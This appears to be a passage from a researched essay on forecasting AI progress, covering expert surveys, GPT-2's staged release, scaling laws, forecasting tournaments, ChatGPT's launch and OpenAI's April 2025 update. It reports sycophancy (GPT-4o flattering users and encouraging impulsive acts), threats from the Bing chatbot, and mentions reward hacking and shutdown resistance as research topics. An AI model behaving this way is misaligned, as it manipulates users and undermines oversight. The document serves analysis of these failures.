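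*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed a more representative group, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It also asked about a more demanding milestone, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported the results of a repeat survey conducted in late 2019, just before GPT-3.

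| Survey | Year | Respondents | Even odds of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | about 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | AI experts | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | 2060 |

These dates depended on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is logically much the same question, the estimate rose from 45 years to 122. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the main American AI association and got answers that look more skeptical, but he asked about superintelligence, which is a harder target than human-level AI. None chose the next ten years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, which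 could mean 2045 or 3000, and 25 percent chose never.

The early part of the forecast range matters more for planning than the middle. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025. The median respondent also gave a 5 percent chance that its long-run effect would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. Multiplying the two gives, very roughly, a 1 in 200 chance that somebody would build a machine with such consequences by 2025. A responsible official would investigate a risk of that size if it concerned a dam.

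The White House council cited Müller and Bostrom's finding of a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the letter at the front of the same report called it "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. The two are consistent only if nearly all of that 50 percent falls in the four years from 2036 to 2040, but Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10 percent chance by 2022. The phrase "at least decades" presented a wide range of estimates as a minimum wait.

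Researchers had a similar gap between their beliefs and their priorities. Grace and colleagues showed them the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy percent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The two answers are consistent if research done that early would have prevented little of the harm (the term *e* in the yardstick).

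In 2016, Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, sent the White House four research topics that he called "shovel ready". One was how to stop a system from resisting shutdown. Another was "reward hacking", in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective by an unintended shortcut.

Such work was also cheap. Bostrom's institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Elon Musk had given another $10 million for grants. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Doubling both institutes' budgets would have cost less than 0.2% of that, so refusing to do even that much is hard to justify given the odds the respondents themselves gave.

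### The people who expected it

A few organizations formed around the idea that AGI was possible and worth preparing for. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, set out to build it. When Google bought the company, its co-founder Demis Hassabis made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with the goal of benefiting humanity as a whole.

The comments the White House received in 2016 give some idea of how others regarded them. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces a selection. The American AI association wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, and blamed the publicity on Bostrom's book and on prominent people from other fields. It also asked for funding for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, so the skepticism didn't extend to all safety work. The Niskanen Center, a think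 tank in Washington, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". It then cited OpenAI as proof that private companies were already thinking about the serious implications, and treated this as a reason for the government to be less concerned.

The minority had low expectations, and MIRI called the White House report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate and recommended some long-term research. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, was more critical. He thought AI's impact would be comparable to that of the evolution of the human brain, not mobile computing as the White House had suggested, and he suspected that officials knew this and didn't want to alarm the public.

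### The staged release of GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The language model, trained on 8 million web pages, could continue an opening passage with a page or more of coherent prose. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. It could also answer questions, summarize and translate to a limited degree without training specific to those tasks, though specialized systems did much better. This was close to the transfer learning that researchers had described to the White House.

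OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), along with the training data and training code. It published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of the size. The company called this an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that others could reproduce the work.

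Headlines dropped these qualifications and called the model "too dangerous" to release. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as "largely (but not exclusively) negative". Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told the company that it was doing the "opposite of open", and fellow researcher Mark Riedl joked that OpenAI had a triple win: good work, extra mystique from withholding it, and a chance to talk about saving the world.

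The digital rights group EFF had a more substantial objection. Security researchers sometimes keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, but EFF argued that nobody could issue a fix to stop society from believing fake text. In its view, delaying release would only leave the public less informed while powerful institutions reproduced the model. OpenAI also had outside defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that developers have to consider how people will misuse what they release.

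OpenAI then released two larger versions, one with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. OpenAI released the full model on November 5, almost nine months after announcing it (Synced, 2019).

OpenAI and its partners used the time to study the model. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company considered the tool too unreliable to use alone.

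By November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse. Its staff had found people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no instances of either. The company admitted that it could not see every threat. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its account of the episode, it noted that state actors are especially hard to observe.

OpenAI was more inclined to release the full GPT-2 model because readers in another Cornell survey found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. NASA's engineers had reasoned about O-ring damage in the same way. Nothing suggests that this reasoning did any harm with GPT-2, but a developer that judges every model against its predecessor can accept a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

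By that standard, withholding the model was at worst a minor mistake. It probably prevented little, since capable groups could build their own, and the nine-month delay mainly inconvenienced researchers who wanted to check the results. The delay also let the company learn, before it released the strongest version, how convincing the text was and how poorly software could detect it.

### Whether it made later warnings easier to dismiss

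Like the Israeli alert of May 1973, OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 may have made later warnings easier to dismiss, and people do remember it as a false alarm. In April 2026, the month Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos, a user called surprisetalk (2026) posted a seven-year-old Slate article, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One reader complained of years of hype and asked for a compilation of such "classic OpenAI moments", though he also said he loved the company's coding tool.

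It is hard to tell whether the GPT-2 story makes people more likely to dismiss new warnings. Anyone who wants to dismiss one can cite the story, but that person might have distrusted AI companies anyway and used GPT-2 only as a convenient example.

The precedent had some success among people who build and study language models. By August 2019, the company Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staged releases. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended outside audits during staged releases and suggested a neutral board to decide who gets early access. But these people were already inclined to worry about misuse, so their approval is little evidence that a later warning would persuade officials or the public.

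Nobody appears to have done a proper test, which would follow the same people from before GPT-2 to a later warning. OpenAI could have made the question less pressing by estimating how likely people were to misuse GPT-2. It only listed possible misuses, so anyone who had read just the headlines would have thought that nine months without known misuse refuted the warning.

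## 2020 to late 2022: GPT-3, confident laboratories and slow governments

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, fifteen months after announcing GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but much the same design. OpenAI was betting that size alone would turn a program that wrote plausible prose into one that could do many tasks, and it had measurements to support this.

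### The bet on scale

The measurements concerned "loss", a number that shows how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that loss falls steadily as developers spend more compute, meaning arithmetic operations, on training:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Cutting it by another 11 percent takes ten times as much compute again, and halving it takes about a million times the original amount. As long as developers enlarged the model and its training data together, the rule held across eight orders of magnitude, and the details of a model's design hardly mattered.

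Kaplan and colleagues said that they had no good explanation for the rule, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust it. Two of their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, so they expected the trend to break down at or before that size, though the exact point was very uncertain.

GPT-3 extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found at most a slight departure from the predicted curve. GPT-2 had shown a limited ability to do tasks it had not been trained for, given only instructions or examples in its input. The researchers also tested the riskier idea that this ability would grow with scale. On one set of factual questions, GPT-2 had answered 4 percent correctly, while GPT-3 answered 29.9 percent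 correctly after seeing some examples.

Other researchers had recently argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". They pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which doubling a model's size had raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 beat the previous best score on that test by 18 points. Brown and colleagues also reported that it did badly on some other tests, including several of reading comprehension. They disclosed that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much.

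### Smooth curves and sudden skills

Nobody could tell from the curve what a larger model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this, comparing loss to the growth of an economy, which doesn't show the technologies behind it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collected examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent right, and the full model 80 percent. On a broad multiple-choice test where guessing would earn 25 percent, all versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, but the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent.

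This can happen because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects very little of that text. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern began in 2020, gives the example of a model that learns to match "he" and "she" to the right names. Readers would notice the improvement at once, but it lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, when the total is still one or two bits. A model could learn to add, or to do something dangerous, with as little effect on the loss curve.

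Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. If an answer counts only when all three of its digits are right, and errors are independent, a rise in score from 8 to 80 percent reflects a smaller rise in accuracy per digit, from about 43 to about 93 percent. Per-digit accuracy would have helped a forecaster who was already tracking it, but not one who had never thought of testing arithmetic.

Untested skills were the larger problem. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, found that they could steer it onto any subject and so use the whole model. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of real defendants in Florida and asked which ones would reoffend, a use that the researchers oppose. Their largest model, which nobody had trained to judge defendants, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When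 the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than that of COMPAS.

The scaling laws therefore helped investors more than anyone responsible for safety. Executives could estimate what a larger model would cost and how much better it would be on average, which Ganguli and colleagues said "de-risked" the investment. Safety teams and regulators needed to know which new skills that model would have, and they had no comparable way to predict them.

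Prediction has since improved, within limits. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, still find that some skills improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. Their method predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about two percentage points, but it uses earlier scores on the same task, so it can't predict a skill nobody has measured.

### Believers and critics

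According to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, most researchers who noticed the GPT-3 paper at first scoffed at the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains, and the title of one response, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", summed up the consensus. Opinion changed once people could try the model. Within about half a year, the paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were saying they had seen it coming. Gwern strongly favors scaling and may remember the skeptics as more uniform than they were, but the hindsight described here resembles that of Fischhoff's students, who misremembered how well they had predicted events.

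Gwern had been surprised too, having expected the gains from larger models to fade at around 100 billion parameters. Extrapolating from GPT-3, he argued that models a hundred or a thousand times larger were affordable and would probably be far more capable, though he said he didn't know what they would learn to do. He wrongly expected few organizations to change course, believing that Google's researchers were too practical for such a gamble and that DeepMind expected to have to build intelligence piece by piece. About a year after GPT-3, companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States, including DeepMind, began announcing models of similar size.

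The best-known critics were Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they argued that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". They based this on 157 tests of common sense, published in full as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. A third researcher, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests because OpenAI refused to give Marcus and Davis access. The company did give some access to the blogger Scott Alexander, who later bet that larger models would fix the kinds of errors Marcus listed, as he recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*.

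Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 made these errors, which mattered to anyone planning to rely on it. But the errors were poor evidence about the next model. Marcus had compiled a similar list for GPT-2 and concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. When bloggers tried the same examples on GPT-3, it handled them well. Errors show that a method has reached its limit only if they persist as the models grow.

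Some skeptics did make predictions about larger models. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* accepted that loss would keep falling and that people would make wonderful things with the models, but predicted that the models would remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That result is hard to reconcile with the prediction, though it doesn't prove that size alone was enough, because developers had by then added training methods that GPT-3 lacked.

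### What the optimists got right, and who left

By 2020 OpenAI had an optimism culture, a shared belief inside a company that its methods will keep working and that its products will do good. The belief about methods deserves more credit than confidence usually does, because OpenAI's researchers had measured a trend, predicted what it implied, spent several million dollars testing the prediction and published the failures along with the successes. Organizations with more money had held back. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the ideas had been there all along and that people had lacked conviction as well as data and compute.

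OpenAI also had a financial reason to believe in its methods. Gwern compared it to a startup, since it had no parent like Google to pay its bills and needed impressive results to raise money for the next model. OpenAI's methods did work, but a company in that position will tend to believe in its methods whether or not they work.

There was much weaker evidence that the products would do good. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models produced more toxic text, and that no standards existed for releasing such models safely, so developers were working out how to do this while already releasing them.

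By then Ganguli's coauthors included several people who had made GPT-3. Dario Amodei, who had guided the scaling research, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with a group of former colleagues. Five of the ten people who wrote the scaling laws paper, including its two lead authors, signed Ganguli's paper as members of Anthropic. So did eight of the thirty-one people who wrote the GPT-3 paper, including the first two listed.

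In later interviews Amodei described the dissenters who founded Anthropic as firm believers in scaling who thought it had to go together with work on safety. That is a founder's account of a rival company, given after the event, and personal disputes may have mattered more than it suggests. But it fits what the group wrote in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. They predicted that more and more companies would build ever-larger models and have strong reasons to release them, despite not knowing what the models could do. They proposed that developers pay people to attack their models before release, that outside bodies get a say in release decisions, and that governments measure what the models could do.

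Anthropic had meanwhile trained its own model, with 52 billion parameters. There was a good case for this, since many of the surprising skills appeared only in large models and so couldn't be studied in small ones. But a disagreement about caution had now produced a second company competing to build larger models, and had taken some of the most worried people out of OpenAI.

### What governments wrote in 2021

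The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context* cited the GPT-3 paper and remarked that few people would have predicted such progress five years earlier. The commission saw "no AI slowdown in sight".

In a footnote on the same page, the commissioners wrote that machine learning systems solve narrow tasks, fail to generalize to related ones and need large amounts of labeled data. This was a fair description of most AI then in use. But two footnotes later they cited Brown and colleagues, whose main finding was that a single model could attempt many tasks from a handful of examples. Turner found the same pattern before disasters, though here the commissioners cited the contrary evidence. They did list more general AI among the research frontiers of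 the next decade, but described existing systems as having "narrow and deep competencies".

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses and put strict duties on "high risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. This approach suits most software, because the same program can be harmless in a game and harmful in a court. But GPT-3 had no particular intended use, and the draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. A company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have faced the strict duties, while the company that trained it, and knew most about its faults, could largely have avoided them. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models before the act became law in 2024.

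The UK government came closest to naming the problem in its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021. In a short section on long-term risk near the end (from page 60), ministers promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI that does not pursue what people want. The Office for AI was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would also work with the security services to consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

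A promise to assess and consider does rather well on the yardstick, because checking whether the government employs anyone who understands the technology costs almost nothing. The weakness was its low priority. Officials had imagined the scenario and written it down, as American officials had with hijacked aircraft, but they put it near the back of a strategy mostly about growth, skills and investment.

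Officials also had some reason to discount what AI companies told them. In 2021 other companies were promising to colonize Mars, replace national currencies and make fusion power cheap, and a plan to build AGI could look similar. But OpenAI had published a trend that anyone could check, and any large government could have afforded to check it. Ganguli estimated that a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million to train; by comparison, the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build. Governments' least excusable omission in 2021 was not paying a small team to test each new model, which they could have done without accepting any forecast about AGI.

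### The forecasters' record

It would be unfair to blame officials for missing something that specialists had also missed, and there are dated forecasts from this period. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had released a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, paid for a contest to forecast AI performance on four tests. The forecasters were participants on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their forecasts with the best scores as of June 30, 2022.

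The best model had scored 6.9 percent on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent, and the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Gopher had taken, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was about 68 percent. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both tests. In 2021 Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected more than 50 percent on MATH as early as 2025, but a Google model reached that level in 2022.

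The MATH forecasters had two excuses. Google published its result on the day the question closed, so a one-day delay would have made their forecast look much better, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid an experienced group called Samotsvety to forecast the 2026 score with no such limit, and Google's 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile of what they expected for 2026. One reader also pointed out a precedent, the rise in LAMBADA scores from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year of that test's publication.

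Progress was somewhat slower than forecast, however, on a test of whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Models were gaining skills faster than forecast while their reliability under attack lagged, which is worse for safety than the reverse.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, though he had no recorded predictions to confirm this. He partly reversed himself a year later, when his follow-up, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, found that AI experts had done fairly well.

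The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger sample. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", who had strong records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The odds that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

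| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single event with odds of 2.3 percent would be weak evidence against the forecasters, but all four surprises were in the same direction. The same advances lay behind several of them, so they were not independent, but bad luck is still an implausible explanation. The participants did not underrate new technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

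The experts were less wrong about AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the formula.

These results give governments a partial defense. An official who consulted the best forecasters in 2022 would have heard that an Olympiad gold by 2025 was very unlikely, with odds of up to 1 in 12. Even so, odds as high as 1 in 12 were ample reason to make inexpensive preparations in case it happened. The tournament was little help in the larger dispute over the risk of human extinction. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did badly, so their scores did not show whose estimate to trust.

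## 2022 to 2025: developers misjudge the effects of their own releases

The forecasters of 2022 misjudged how fast language models would improve, while OpenAI's mistake that November was about how the public would respond to a model whose abilities it already knew well. A developer can misjudge a model's capability (what it can do), its uptake (how many people will use it, and how much) or its effects on users. Tests before release mostly measure capability, but the most serious mistakes from 2022 to 2025 concerned uptake and effects.

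### A "low-key research preview"

OpenAI started building ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on one of its language models, in early 2022. The beta testers were unenthusiastic because they didn't know what to talk to it about, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data. "None of us were that enamored by it," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of ChatGPT in a Forbes article quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). OpenAI shelved ChatGPT that fall and revived it in November, after the alternatives failed to catch on with its own staff.

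Doubts about ChatGPT continued up to its launch. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled in an OpenAI podcast (2025) that Ilya Sutskever asked it ten hard questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Brockman told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023).

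OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Its leaders called it a "low-key research preview", and many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice that it was out. Others had started a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduces. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced a million users within five days.

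On ChatGPT's first day, Nick Turley, who now runs it, wondered whether the dashboard was broken. On the second day he thought the chatbot might be a local craze in Japan, on the third he was sure that interest would fade, and on the fourth he decided that it would change the world. After several weeks of growth, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still told staff at the Christmas party that the excitement would die down. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* cites an outside estimate that about 100 million people used the site within two months.

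OpenAI had prepared for ChatGPT to be a small experiment. The company ran out of chips and database connections, and the site kept going down. In January 2023 Altman said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", which was about in line with the highest bet in the pool.

### Why insiders guessed low

The people who built ChatGPT considered its underlying model old. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that outside developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year before ChatGPT's release. His colleague John Schulman said that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ substantially in raw capability on standard benchmarks.

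OpenAI had trained the model on human ratings of its answers in conversation, so users no longer had to work out how to word their requests. It had also added a chat window, which it had built earlier that year for a demonstration to Bill Gates, and let anyone sign up for free.

Chen thinks that people who build models get used to their abilities so quickly that they can't see them as a newcomer would. OpenAI's staff took a familiar model to be unremarkable, which is nearly the reverse of the mistake Schelling described, in which planners took an unfamiliar event to be improbable. The staff were mostly right about capability, but the benchmarks didn't measure how easy a model was to use, and Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, admitted that the conversational training helped much more than expected.

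The same familiarity affected the safety review. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that ChatGPT produced some unwanted answers, but that the older model produced them too, so the risk "felt fine". Schulman judged ChatGPT by whether it was more factual and safer than models already available. OpenAI had compared the full GPT-2 with its predecessor in much the same way. Both are examples of the sliding standard, which has a further weakness when a product becomes popular. If ChatGPT gave harmful answers half as often as the older model but had a hundred times as many users, it would give fifty times as many harmful answers. The benefits would grow too, so this is not an argument against releasing ChatGPT, but a developer that misjudges how many people will use a product will also misjudge the total harm.

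More users also find more faults. If something goes wrong in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance of missing it, so passing the test doesn't prove that the fault is absent. A million conversations will produce about ten cases. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* gives a harmless example in which ChatGPT, asked to repeat the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp", returned a definition of the word "distribute".

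OpenAI's executives give this as a reason to release early and learn from use, which is reasonable for faults the company will notice and can reverse. But this is also a reason to start with a limited number of users and have someone look for harm. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone on its first day, and some of its safety staff didn't know about the release.

### Galactica, Bing and Google's alarm

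Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles. Meta announced that the model could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Critics objected that it could produce false or misleading articles that looked plausible. Meta took the demo down after two days, according to *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, or three, according to The Conversation, but left the code available.

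ChatGPT also made things up, and VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* notes that OpenAI said so clearly in its announcement. Meta had offered Galactica as an aid to science, where invented facts do particular damage, and that seems to have mattered more than any difference in quality. Meta had misjudged the effects of its release, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, objected to the criticism, as insiders often do when outsiders complain. Withdrawing the model answered a fair complaint and gave up little, since researchers could still get it, though the decision looks timid in light of ChatGPT's success.

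Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to move quickly, because Google handled more than 90 percent of web searches and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, about 3 percent. In February 2023 Microsoft introduced a Bing chatbot that ran on a newer OpenAI model. In long conversations the chatbot produced threats, and it declared its love to a New York Times columnist (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

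Microsoft was right that people would want to talk to a search engine, but misjudged how the chatbot would behave in long conversations. It probably worried less about unsettling a few users than about competing in search, though this is inferred from its incentives, not its internal records. Long conversations were still a problem in August 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that its own safeguards could "degrade" in them.

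Google had built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared. According to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of an interview with Schulman, they were designed around personas, and people used them more for fun than for work. Google had not released a general-purpose chatbot to the public as OpenAI did, and it had reason to be cautious, because people judge a search company harshly for a single wrong answer. After ChatGPT appeared, Google reportedly declared a "code red". Search brought in about 60 percent of its revenue, so the alarm was proportionate to the threat to its business. But Google's caution could not protect anyone from chatbots once a competitor had released one, and declaring an emergency doesn't show whether a company will change its routines or mainly spend more, as Gilbert's newspapers did.

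### Whether anyone could have predicted the demand

Perhaps nobody can predict which products the public will take to, and so there is no failure to explain. There is good evidence for this. Fedus knew of many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot and thought "the odds were stacked against us". The beta testers had been unenthusiastic, and Galactica had just failed in public. Google and Meta understood the technology and had a strong incentive to spot a large market, but they missed it too. Three months after the launch, Leike said of the chatbot's popularity, "we don't understand".

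Every recorded guess about demand at OpenAI was too low, though if demand were simply unpredictable, we would expect some to be too high. This is weak evidence of a general bias toward low guesses, because colleagues influence one another and journalists report surprise hits more often than surprise flops.

The rival view, that demand is unpredictable, largely excuses the bad forecast but not the lack of preparation, because anyone who believes it should plan for a wide range of outcomes. People in a betting pool give their best guess, not the chance of a million users. If OpenAI's staff had put that chance at even 5 percent, it would have been worth telling the whole safety team about the launch, limiting sign-ups and assigning someone to look for harm, since these steps would have taken very little effort.

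The argument is even weaker for effects on users, because by 2025 OpenAI had five years of evidence that people become attached to chatbots.

### What OpenAI knew about attachment

In 2020 Replika, a company whose app let people create a chatbot friend, was using OpenAI's technology. Many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

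Employees debated the use in memos. Some thought it was too risky, and others thought adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

In 2024 OpenAI gave outside testers a more humanlike voice feature, and some of them told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The company then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on its first study of users' emotional well-being. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may do harm, or troubled people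 may use ChatGPT more.

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked his deputies to look into it. But the team that investigated misuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. The dangers the team was looking for were real, but they were also what Turner calls a decoy, because they drew attention away from users' distress.

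### The April 2025 update, step by step

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. That month's update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it, and adjusting the model to produce more answers that score well. For this update, the engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

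The engineers made many versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users. None measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI then gave the surviving versions to a small share of users. They preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The company counted this as evidence for HH, but the evidence was not independent, because engineers had trained the model partly to win approval. A model that had learned to flatter users would do as well on this test as one that had learned to help them.

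The last step was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some reported that HH felt slightly off. According to OpenAI's review, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the formal test reports never mentioned the channel's discussion, but in that case the people making the decision lacked a good way to hear about it.

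OpenAI's leaders then asked whether they should withhold an update with good metrics "based only on the subjective flags" of its testers. This framing left the testers to prove that something was wrong. NASA's managers had treated the Thiokol engineers similarly on the eve of the Challenger launch, with far more at stake. The testers' objections didn't oblige anyone to stop the update, and OpenAI released it, which the review calls "the wrong call". By the yardstick, the decision was a clear underreaction. A delay of a few weeks would have done little harm, since the existing model worked, while a flawed update could affect the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

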